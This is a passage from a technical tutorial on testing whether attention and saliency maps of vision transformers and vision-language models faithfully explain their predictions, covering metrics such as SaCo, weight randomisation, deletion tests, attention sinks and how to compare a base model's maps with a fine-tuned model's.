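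Suppose three groups have saliences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one separately lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. The first group has a higher salience than the second, but removing it lowers the probability less, so that pair contributes −0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and contribute 0.5 and 0.2. The contributions add up to 0.4 and their absolute values to 1.0, so the result is 0.4/1.0, or 0.4.

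Wu and colleagues scored ten explanation methods and a random map on three vision transformers and three image datasets. The random map always scored near zero on SaCo. Four common metrics that remove pixels cumulatively did not reliably distinguish it from advanced methods, and on some of them the random map beat Partial LRP (AttnLRP's predecessor) and the 2020 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf. Integrated gradients came first on three of these metrics and last on the fourth, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

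Deletion curves can still be informative, since they separated several methods from chance in the MRI study once it used attention masking. Wu and colleagues themselves suspect that the steep early fall in confidence comes partly from the unnatural images that pixel removal creates.

On ImageNet, the SaCo scores for four kinds of attention map were:

| | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
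| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Gradients helped more than combining layers did, which fits the MRI results. Even the best of these scores is far from 1.

SaCo's ranking of explanation methods can change with K, the number of groups. Raw attention and ATTCAT, another attention-based method, both scored 0.32 with 5 groups, but with 20 groups raw attention scored 0.14 and ATTCAT 0.36. The sign in step 4 also ignores the size of an effect, so a difference of 0.001 between two groups counts as much as a difference of 0.5. Like other masking tests, SaCo can miss redundant evidence because it removes one group at a time.

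An outlier token can dominate the score too. In the earlier example, one outlier receives as much attention as all 20 object patches together. With 10 groups, the top group contains the outlier and almost all of the object patches, and pairs that include this group carry about 98% of the total weight. If removing this group lowers confidence the most, the map scores close to 1, even if the object patches caused the whole drop and the outlier caused none of it.

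### Randomising the model's weights

A map that highlights edges can look like an explanation of any model that recognises objects. To catch such maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed changing the model instead of the image:

1. Compute the map with the trained model.
2. Replace the classifier's weights with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image.
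3. Move toward the input one layer at a time, randomising each layer and keeping the later ones random.
4. Compare every new map with the original, for example by rank correlation.

A variant of the test randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained. If the map barely changes in either version, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. For a simple model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation consists of the two weights, so it changes whenever they do.

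A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the two tests showed that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, don't depend on the model's parameters or training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested passed fully. Some similarity scores also rated maps as different when they looked almost the same, so a single score isn't enough to compare maps.

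The first step, randomising the classifier, doesn't change raw attention or rollout maps, because neither method uses the classifier. These maps change only when the randomisation reaches weights that affect the attention they display.

Replacing the query and key matrices will almost always change an attention map, so passing this part of the test is weak evidence that the original map was faithful. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own interpretable vision transformer, starting with the deepest layers. The new maps had low similarity to the originals, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the trained weights.

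Failing a sanity check does not always show that a map is unfaithful, either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients passed. When an image contains a single object, the maps of a trained and a random model may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

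### Stability, and a metric that measures noise

The largest recent comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which ran 13 methods on eight backbones (seven transformers and one convolutional network) with 1,000 photographs. Rollout could run only on the plain ViT-B/16. Its scores there, beside those of Grad-CAM, were:

| Measure | Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the map under slight changes to the image (lower is more stable) | 0.090 | 1.939 |
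| Brightest point inside the object's box (random: 0.61) | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Concentration of the map | 0.126 | 0.706 |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | −0.120 | 0.013 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | −0.023 | −0.001 |

Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods, but its brightest point landed on the object hardly more often than a random point would. Its map had low concentration, meaning it was nearly flat, which helps explain both results. A flat map changes little when the image does. Stability alone doesn't show that a map is faithful, because a map that ignored the image completely would be perfectly stable.

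Papers sometimes use "faithfulness" to mean stability. A 2024 proposal for "Faithful Vision Transformers" adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, so that an attacker's small changes have less effect on the map. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, broadly reproduced the gain in robustness, although most of their baseline scores were lower than in the original. They object that the proposal's definition of faithfulness mostly describes robustness, and would call the result a robust ViT.

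The benchmark's two faithfulness measures are less useful than one would expect from their names. Faithfulness correlation alters 224 random pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and records the change in the output. It repeats this 20 times and correlates the changes with the map's values at those pixels. With so few pixels altered, most changes in the output were probably tiny. The scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, and correlations computed from 20 unrelated pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance. The benchmark's statistical test found no difference between methods on this measure (p = 0.57).

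The faithfulness estimate is somewhat more informative, and rollout scored lowest on it of all 13 methods on ViT-B/16. But differences between methods on this measure just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and that analysis excluded rollout because rollout was run on only one backbone. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that rollout maps are stable and poorly localised, but only weak evidence that they are unfaithful.

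### Agreement with annotations and gaze

Localisation scores, which measure plausibility, need their own baselines. In the benchmark, the average object box covered 59% of the photograph, so a random point would land inside the box more than half the time. On Swin, Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the box in every image, but only 51% of the map's total brightness was on the object itself.

For *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025), Chung, Won and colleagues asked medical experts to draw boxes around the disease in 50 images from each of four datasets, which showed colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus and bone abnormalities. They trained ViT-B/16 models from four starting points, giving 16 combinations of dataset and model. In 14 of these combinations, the brightest point of the last-layer attention map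 was inside the box more often than the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map. The 2020 method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf usually matched the whole box better than attention did.

Some of Chung and colleagues' results show why agreement with annotations can't stand in for faithfulness. For inflammation of the oesophagus, the model trained from scratch classified 69% of images correctly, while one with supervised pretraining classified 85% correctly. Yet attention peaked inside the annotated box in 98% of cases for the model trained from scratch, compared with 88% for the pretrained one. For polyps, the attention figures were 96% and 36%, although the pretrained model was again more accurate. These scores don't establish which model relied on the diseased tissue, because nobody removed it from the images. Chung and colleagues warn that spurious correlations can make evaluation against annotations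 misleading.

Comparing maps with human gaze has the same limits. In October 2025, Ayyar and colleagues scored seven methods on both gaze and deletion, using 284 photographs of Mexican buildings with recordings of where people looked while identifying the architectural style. The class-specific version of their own method, RFEM, came first on both, with 0.807 for agreement with gaze (0.5 is chance) and 0.282 for deletion (lower is better). AttnLRP came third on deletion, with 0.315, but sixth on gaze, with 0.615. Rollout was near the bottom on both, with 0.345 and 0.702.

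The mismatch was larger on 1,000 everyday scenes, where people had pointed with a mouse instead of having their eyes tracked. AttnLRP had the best deletion score, 0.312, but the worst agreement with the human maps by the same measure, 0.494. Its plain correlation with those maps was among the highest, so the plausibility measures also disagreed with each other. Deletion scores ranged only from 0.312 to 0.325, so the ranking is less certain than it was for the buildings.

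The model may use different parts of the image than people do, so AttnLRP was not necessarily wrong where its results differed from people's.

### Why the rankings conflict

Depending on the study, rollout beats Grad-CAM easily or loses to it badly:

| Images | Test | Rollout | Grad-CAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | Deletion, attention masking | 0.413 | 0.336 | 0.512 |
| Semiconductor wafers | Deletion, pixels set to zero | 0.211 | 0.492 | 0.480 |
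| Mexican buildings | Deletion | 0.345 | 0.414 | not given |
| Everyday photographs | Brightest point in the box (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The last row measures plausibility, so it conflicts least with the others. The results for breast MRI and for the wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* disagree most, since both studies used deletion on a vision transformer. The wafer study averages its rollout score over three training runs, but takes its Grad-CAM and random scores from a separate comparison on the ViT.

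One likely cause is the difference between versions of Grad-CAM. An example picture in the wafer paper shows a blank Grad-CAM map for the ViT. Grad-CAM produces a blank map when it is applied to the final patch tokens, because they receive no gradient. If the maps in the test were similar, Grad-CAM's near-random score is little evidence of how it performs when applied earlier in the network. Results can also depend on the software even without this failure. Nishankar and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with two pieces of software, and its average instability was 1.94 with one and 0.27 with the other.

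Zero is a more natural fill on wafer maps than extreme black is on a scan, because it is the normal value for the area outside the wafer. But it isn't neutral, since filling the gaps with a blurred version of the image instead reversed the study's ranking of its four model families.

The models differ as well. The wafer classifier was a tiny ViT with three heads per layer, trained from scratch on 64-by-64-pixel images with sparse defects. Averaging three heads may blur the map less than averaging 12, and rollout may pick out a few isolated defects more easily than a lesion in textured tissue. Neither study tests these explanations.

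The wafer study also includes RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives high values to areas that tend to be visible when the model's confidence is high. RISE scored about 0.1 on the deletion test for all four model families, far better than rollout. It has an advantage because it builds its map by setting pixels to zero, as the deletion test also does. Still, its score shows that a much better ranking of the pixels was possible on that test, and that beating a random ranking is an easy standard to meet.

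### The minimum to ask of a published map

A paper that presents a map as an explanation should report at least these tests, run on the same model and with the same recipe as the map:

1. Deletion and insertion curves beside those of several random rankings, with confidence intervals. A centre-only map should be a further baseline if the objects tend to be in the middle.
2. The same curves with a second method of removal. One of the two should be attention masking if the architecture allows it, and the paper should report any change in the ranking.
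3. A separate removal of the highlighted area in each image that the paper prints, compared with removing equally large areas elsewhere. Good average scores don't guarantee that a particular picture is faithful. SaCo extends this kind of comparison to the whole map.
4. A map for a second class, if the paper uses the map to explain why the model chose the first. Two identical maps can't explain the choice.
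5. Weight randomisation from the classifier down to the first layer, with at least two measures of similarity.

Researchers can also report how well a map agrees with annotations or gaze, with separate random and centre baselines for that comparison. This agreement measures plausibility and can't replace any of these results.

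## Attention maps of vision-language models that answer questions

In a vision-language model, the attention map for an answer depends on the layer, the head and the answer token one chooses. Besides using these maps to explain answers, people take sharp attention on the right object as a sign that the answer is correct.

### From an answer token to the image

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the map for one token, layer and head has 576 weights in a 24 by 24 grid. It is easy to pick the wrong token, because a language model predicts each word at the position before it. If the answer is "red", the model predicts that word at the last position of the prompt. The map for "red" shows what the model attended to after that prediction.

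LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, so most people average them. Averaging hides the few heads that respond to the question. Suppose three heads each give a patch on the relevant object a weight of 0.30, and the other 1,021 each give it 0.0005. The patch's average weight is then about 0.0014. A corner patch that gets a uniform 0.01 from every head appears about seven times as bright.

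Attention also differs between layers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tracked attention through the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 paid the image little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the evidence a person had marked. Averaging over all the layers mixes these focused maps with flat ones.

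For a long answer, the attention map is also averaged over tokens. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SPD-Faith Bench* that Qwen2.5-VL's attention to the image falls steadily as the model writes out its reasoning, so early tokens dominate an average of the raw weights. Rescaling each token's image weights to sum to 1 before averaging makes tokens that barely drew on the image count as much as those that drew on it heavily.

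### Visual attention sinks

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B for words such as "knife" and "cup" and found that the same irrelevant patches received high attention each time. They call these patches visual attention sinks.

The vectors of these patches have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, which are also extreme in the beginning-of-text token, a well-known attention sink in language models. The same two are the sink dimensions of LLaMA-2, the language model on which LLaVA-1.5-7B is built. This suggests that the sinks come from the language model, although they resemble the outlier tokens of image encoders.

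To identify sinks, Kang and colleagues compute a score for each token's vector x as it enters a layer:

φ(x) = max |x[d]| / √(mean of all squared entries of x)

The maximum runs over the sink dimensions d, and a token counts as a sink if its score is at least 20. For example, if the root mean square of a vector's entries is 1.5 and its largest entry in absolute value in the sink dimensions is −60, the token scores 40 and is a sink. The test doesn't use the attention weights, so it won't remove a patch merely because it is bright on the attention map. It requires knowing the sink dimensions, which differ between language models.

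Removing the sinks had little effect on the model's performance, so their content seems to matter little to the answer. But when Kang and colleagues moved some of the attention on the sinks to other image tokens, in heads they had selected for their focus on the image, performance improved on a range of tasks without further training.

A simple way to check for sinks without using sink dimensions is to draw the maps for several unrelated words of the same prompt or answer. Patches that are bright in all of them are probably sinks. *Seeing but Not Believing* instead replaces a patch with the average of its neighbours if it is more than ten times as bright as the brightest of them. This removes isolated spots, but it would miss two sinks side by side and could erase a small object that fills a single patch.

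### The few heads that localise

Attention maps are much less blurry when the heads are chosen well. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Kang and colleagues argue that a few heads are enough for visual grounding, the task of finding the image region that a phrase describes.

In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) selected such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. A separate detector drew boxes around the objects mentioned in each step of the model's reasoning about an image. For each head, they divided the average attention inside the boxes by the highest attention anywhere in the image, then correlated this score with whether the model's final answer was correct. The two most correlated heads were both in layer 22 of 36. The best two of so many heads could score well by chance, but a similar correlation on a second dataset makes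 this less likely.

A head whose attention matches bounding boxes may still have no influence on what the model writes. *Gaze Heads* (2026) provides stronger evidence of influence by intervening on heads whose attention follows the part of the image that the model is describing. It steers their attention toward a chosen region and checks whether the model describes that region instead. Steering these heads worked much better than steering randomly chosen heads from the same range of layers.

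*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) searched for heads by their function in a different task and compared them with the published list of gaze heads. Of the 32 heads it found that read content from the image, 23 were among the top 100 on the list, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Only 7 of the 50 heads that served other steps were in the top 100. A map from gaze heads can therefore show which region the model is reading, but it leaves out most of the heads that the model uses before and after that step.

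### Attention at the border, evidence in the centre

Berger and colleagues also measured where attention falls on average. They gave four models 1,800 pairs of images and questions for which people had marked the relevant region. For any set of patches, they divided its share of the attention by its share of the image, so a value of 1 means no preference. They compared the outermost ring of patches with everything inside it:

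| | Border ring | Centre | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64 (top left) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29 (bottom left) |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79 (top right) |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86 (top right) |
| Regions marked by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87 (not on the border) |

All four models gave more attention to the image border, while the marked evidence lay mostly inside it. The patch with the most attention was always in a corner. As a rough baseline, one should therefore expect a bright corner in any single map, whatever the question.

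The preference for the border as a whole is weaker than the preference for the corners. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures imply that the ring of border patches made up about 29% of the patches and received about 34% of the attention. A grid with that proportion of border patches has roughly 170 patches in total, so the top-left corner would hold almost 4% of the attention, more than half of the ring's surplus. Much of this model's border bias may therefore come from a sink in one corner. By the same calculation, most of the surplus in GLM-4.1V-Thinking is spread along the rest of the ring.

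LLaVA has a different bias. Berger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the model attended too much to the lower part of the image, possibly because those patches come last in the sequence and so are closest to the question. Dividing each new map by an average over many unrelated questions would reduce either bias.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

If attention is tightly focused, is the answer more likely to be right? Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this idea in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Their method, the VLM Reliability Probe, averages the attention in each layer over all heads and all answer tokens, rescales it to sum to 1, and computes two numbers:

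- The spatial entropy, −Σ m log m, where m is the share of attention on each patch. It is 0 if one patch has all the attention and about 6.4 if 576 patches share it equally.
- The fragmentation. They keep the brightest patches, using a cutoff of the top 30% of the attention, count the separate areas that these patches form, and subtract 1. A single connected area scores 0.

The main sample had 3,090 questions: 1,000 from the POPE benchmark about whether an object was present, 2,000 about counting or spatial relations, and 90 open-ended questions. The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for fragmentation. Both 95% confidence intervals were within 0.05 of zero, so any linear relationship in this sample was tiny.

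Pooling such different questions could hide a relationship, because what a good map looks like depends on the question. Counting requires a separate area of attention for each object. In one photograph of three baseball players, attention did form three separate areas, yet LLaVA answered "Four" with 92% confidence. For a question such as whether the day is rainy, scattered attention may be appropriate. But the result was much the same on POPE alone, where every question has the same form.

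The table gives results on POPE as AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal that ranks answers at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and fragmentation | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe trained on the attention maps of all layers | 0.725 | not given | not given |
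| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe trained on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

A probe here is a small model that learns to predict from the larger model's internal data whether its answer is correct. The hidden state is the vector that a layer passes on. The attention probe scored 0.725, so the maps contain some information about correctness, but in a form that a person looking at a heatmap wouldn't recognise.

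The gap between 0.725 and 0.956 probably overstates the difference between the two sources. The attention probe had 18,432 inputs, many more than the benchmark had questions, so it may have had too few examples to learn from. The hidden-state result also depends on the layer and the model. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored 0.620, lower than the attention probe, and PaliGemma's best layer reached 0.738.

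A more important limit is that entropy and fragmentation don't measure where attention falls. A map focused on a sink in the corner is as sharp as one focused on the object, and Mann and colleagues don't describe removing sinks. When they repeated the analysis with the heads that contributed most directly to the output, the best combination of attention features explained 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma and less than 1% for the other two models. The near-zero correlations are therefore good evidence against trusting sharpness in ordinary averaged maps, but much weaker evidence about whether attention to the right region predicts a correct answer.

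### The missing random mask

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention, which lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, even though its shape doesn't predict whether an answer is correct.

They report no comparison with masking a random 30% of patches. Losing almost a third of an image could easily lower accuracy by several points wherever the masked patches are, so the experiment doesn't show that the attended patches mattered more than others. The omission is odd because they ran the same kind of control for neurons. Disabling the five neurons their probe had selected lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 2 points, while disabling five random ones had no effect.

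A month later, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported the same correlations and masking losses. The two papers share most of their authors and use the same 3,090 questions, so the second is not an independent replication.

### The right region and the wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* tests whether models attend to the relevant part of an image. It uses images on which people had marked the evidence needed for each question, and compares attention to the marked patches with attention to the rest. In the deeper layers of several model families, the marked patches received much more attention than the others, whether the answer was right or wrong. In the paper's examples, the models refused to answer, invented something or gave a partly correct answer while attending to the right place.

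These are averages, so attention may have missed the evidence in some of the wrong answers. Lv and colleagues found both patterns when they asked models to describe small differences between two pictures. Sometimes almost no attention was on the part that had changed. In other cases attention was on the changed part, but the text described the change incorrectly.

The word "seeing" slightly overstates the data, because high attention on a patch doesn't mean that the information there was good enough to answer the question, or that the model interpreted it correctly. Some of the information was evidently useful, since accuracy improved for LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models when the researchers used the deep-layer maps to highlight regions of the image and asked the question again. They had already selected the best tenth of the layers using about 100 images with marked evidence, so the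 result applies to those layers and not to an average over all layers.

An attention map can mark input that the model needs without indicating whether the answer is right. If a model misreads a price tag of 18 dollars as 13, covering the tag would change the answer, so a faithful map should highlight the tag even though the answer is wrong. Masking tests measure how much an answer depends on a region. Testing whether a map can warn of errors requires a different measure, its correlation with correctness.

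### Masking tests with a control

In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) masked the image regions that received the most attention from their model. Accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about fine visual details, fell by 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions reduced accuracy by only 6.1 points.

This is a proper control, and it leaves little doubt that the highlighted regions mattered. But the attention comes from the visual grounder, a separate module that Zhu and colleagues added, rather than from the answer tokens of an ordinary model. The grounder attends to the image at each step and passes what it extracts to the language model. During training, it was rewarded for matching the attention of another strong model. The benchmark also makes a large gap more likely, because a random mask will usually miss a small detail. The result is evidence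 that a module trained to find relevant regions can have faithful maps, but it doesn't show whether the usual answer-to-image maps are faithful.

For those, *AnswerMap* provides a better test. Its own maps don't use attention. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The method needs 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for hiding one cell at a time, and doesn't need access to the weights.

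The paper compares these maps with others using two tests. In the agreement test, Qwen3-VL-4B points to an object, and the score is the probability that the map ranks the cell at that point above a random cell. The deletion test greys out the eight cells, out of 64, that the map ranks highest, and the score is the share of previously correct answers that change.

| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing | Answers changed, text in photographs | Answers changed, general questions |
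|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021) | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention from the best layer did much worse than the three methods above it in the table on both kinds of question. Weighting attention by gradients helped a lot, as it did in image classifiers.

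The agreement score of 0.380 is worse than chance, which *AnswerMap* attributes to attention sinks. If there are only a few sinks, they can't fully explain the result, because the score depends on the order of the cells and a few very bright ones can lower it only slightly. A broad preference for the border over the centre, where the objects tend to be, would better explain the low score. The comparison also uses whole layers of attention, so a few well-chosen heads might have done much better.

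*AnswerMap* also has limits. If the object appears twice, in opposite corners, the map also highlights the two empty corners where their rows and columns cross. The method also prompts the model with a different question from the one being explained. The map shows where the model recognises something when it is given only a strip of the image, and the deletion test connects this to the original answer.

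When Qwen3-VL-4B answered that an object was present, the highest value in these maps separated objects that were present from those that were absent with an AUROC of 0.833. This is probably because each value comes from the model's own answers about part of the image, so a low maximum means that the model didn't recognise the object in any strip. Attention is always distributed across the input, even if the object is absent.

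### When the question gives the answer away

Deletion tests can also give a good map a low score. If the wording of a question lets the model guess the answer, hiding the relevant part of the image has little effect. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) give an example in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", deleting the region that a person had marked as the racket hardly changed the model's confidence.

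Their alternative, Synergistic Faithfulness, removes patches and words both separately and together. Let f be the model's confidence with everything present, and let f with a subscript be its confidence after removing the top-ranked patches, the top-ranked words, or both. The deletion half of the metric is

S = f_both − f_patches − f_words + f

Suppose the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.2 when both the patches and the words are removed. If removing either one alone lowers it to 0.4, then S = 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.3. The positive result means the model's confidence depended on the patches and words in combination. If removing either one alone leaves the confidence at 0.9, S is −0.7, because each can replace the other. The full metric repeats the calculation while removing increasing shares of the input, repeats it again while adding patches and words to an empty input, and averages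 the two results.

Ky and colleagues scored eight explanation methods and a random ranking on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method, had the highest average score, 0.102, and attention rollout averaged 0.101. Two methods designed for vision-language models, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, scored 0.081, not much above the random ranking's 0.073.

The differences between the methods are small. AttnLRP's lead over random was 0.029, while scores for individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.13. The lead is statistically significant because there were many questions, but it would be of little use for judging a single map. The metric evaluates the ranking of words as well as patches, so Rollout's good result here may partly reflect how well it ranks words. That would help explain why its result was near random in the deletion test on images.

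Ky and colleagues also found that removing only patches and removing only words produced unrelated rankings of the methods (a rank correlation of −0.06). They treat this as a failure of single-input tests, but it could equally mean that some methods are better at ranking patches and others at ranking words. The tennis racket example is a more convincing argument for testing the two together. A practical way to do this is to ask each question once with a blank image and set aside those the model still answers correctly before running a deletion test.

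### Old and small models

The three models in the Reliability Probe date from 2023 and 2024 and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Mann and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of that size and acknowledge that attention may be more closely linked to correctness in larger ones. The strongest models of late 2026 are much larger, and their developers don't release the weights, so outsiders can't draw attention maps for them. *AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and was run on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol through the public interface, but only as a demonstration.

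Newer open models have the same kinds of noise, since the border bias appears in Qwen3-VL and three other recent families. How well attention performs varies more between models. In the agreement test, attention from the best layer scored 0.380 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which is worse than chance. It scored 0.634 in the 8-billion version, which is clearly better than chance and made it the strongest of the rival methods. Scores can differ this much between two sizes of the same model, so a result from LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence about any current model. Anyone who relies on an attention map should run the masking test on the model that produced it.

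## How to compare a base model's maps with a fine-tuned model's

Two attention maps of the same image can differ because fine-tuning changed the model, or because the scripts cropped the image differently, used separate colour scales or loaded the wrong weights. Even without such mistakes, some difference is almost certain, since nearly any further training alters the attention weights somewhere. A comparison is informative only if it shows a change beyond what irrelevant training would cause.

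### Choices to make before drawing a map

These steps settle the choices before anyone has seen a map:

1. Load the exact checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. A model with the same name and architecture is not good enough.
2. Load the fine-tuned weights, including any LoRA weights, and check that the model reproduces its reported accuracy.
3. Draw a probe set of a few hundred images at random from data that the fine-tuning didn't use, and save the list.
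4. Run both models with the same resolution, cropping and pixel normalisation.
5. For a vision-language model, fix the prompt and the answer text.
6. Fix the layer, the head or averaging rule, the query token and the method of computing the map.
7. Name the measure that will test the claim, and the direction in which it should move.
8. Draw both maps on one colour scale, with a difference map beside them on a two-colour scale centred on zero.
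9. Choose the images to print by a rule.

It is easy to leave out the LoRA weights by mistake. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, warns that running a LoRA checkpoint through an unmodified CLIP model measures the pretrained model instead. The two maps then match perfectly, which looks like evidence that LoRA preserved the model's attention. Computing the difference between the maps with the LoRA weights off and then on can catch this mistake. The difference should be zero with the weights off and nonzero in at least one layer with them on.

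Xia's probe sets contained 200 satellite images and 222 pet photographs, all held out from training. A second probe set of general photographs would show whether a change is limited to images from the new task.

Two vision-language models may answer the same question differently. Their maps then correspond to different words, and a difference between the maps may have nothing to do with how the models process the image. Feeding both models the same answer and reading the weights at the same positions avoids this. If one model gives that answer a very low probability, its map may be unrepresentative, so the caption should report the probability of the answer under each model.

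A simple rule is enough for choosing which images to print. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) chose example photographs from several test sets by taking the first three suitable classes in sorted order and the first file in each folder.

### Measures of a single map

Let p be the base model's map and q the fine-tuned model's map, each with N patches. The usual first step is to drop the CLS token's weight on itself and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This hides changes in the patches' total weight. If the CLS token's weight on itself rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the patches' total falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the rescaled map can stay the same. The CLS token's weight on itself is therefore worth reporting separately.

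Attention entropy, H = −Σ p_j log p_j, has the same formula as the spatial entropy in the VLM Reliability Probe. It rises as attention spreads out, reaching log N when attention is equal across all N patches. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and its exponential is an effective number of patches, which is easier to interpret. On a 49-patch grid, a 2% fall in entropy from 3.50 to 3.43 nats reduces the effective number of patches from about 33 to 31.

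The 95% attention fraction is the smallest number of patches that together hold 95% of the attention, divided by the total number of patches, N. It depends mostly on the faint patches, and on a 49-patch grid it can only change in steps of about two percentage points.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |p_i − p_j| / (2N)

It is 0 for even attention and approaches 1 as attention concentrates on one patch.

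None of the three measures depends on where the attention is. Shuffling the patches of a map doesn't change its scores, so a model whose attention moved from the lesion to the border of a scan could have the same scores as before.

### Measures that compare two maps

To detect attention that moved, one has to compare the maps patch by patch. Cosine similarity is

Σ p_j q_j / (√Σ p_j² · √Σ q_j²)

It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no patches. Total variation is

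½ Σ |p_j − q_j|

This is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one map into the other. Jain and Wallace used a third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each map with the average of the two, m:

½ Σ p_j log(p_j/m_j) + ½ Σ q_j log(q_j/m_j)

It ranges from 0 to about 0.69 nats.

The table applies the measures to a base map of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and two possible maps after fine-tuning. In one, the peak moved to the second patch, and in the other, the attention became even across the four patches.

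| | Base map | Peak moved: (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | Even: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| 95% fraction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity with base | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Total variation from base | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from base | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Entropy and the Gini coefficient detect the flattening but not the move. The 95% fraction detects neither, because reaching 95% takes all four patches in every case. The last three measures detect both changes but don't distinguish between them, so a good report gives at least one measure of each kind.

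Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it squares the weights, so the largest ones dominate. Take the earlier example of a map with one outlier token at 0.40, 20 object patches at 0.02 each, and 175 background patches sharing the remaining 0.20. Suppose fine-tuning swaps the weights of the object patches with those of 20 background patches and leaves the outlier unchanged. The cosine similarity is still 0.96, although the total variation is 0.38. Total variation is the safer choice if a map might contain outliers.

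None of these measures accounts for how far attention moves. Moving it to the neighbouring patch scores the same as moving it across the image, so a one-patch shift along the edge of an object can look like a large change. Blurring both maps slightly before comparing them reduces this effect.

A CLS map also omits the attention of all the other tokens. Ponnock measures cross-row redundancy, which is the average cosine similarity between each token's attention row (after thresholding) and the average row of its head. It is high if all tokens attend to the same places. Before running the experiment, Ponnock predicted that a model trained to copy a pretrained model's attention would be more "overfocused" than one fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The copying model had lower entropy (3.61 nats against 4.14), which supports the prediction, but also lower redundancy (0.468 against 0.513),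 which contradicts it. The prediction didn't specify a measure, so the result depends on which one is used.

### Percentages and averages

Studies often report the relative change of a measure M:

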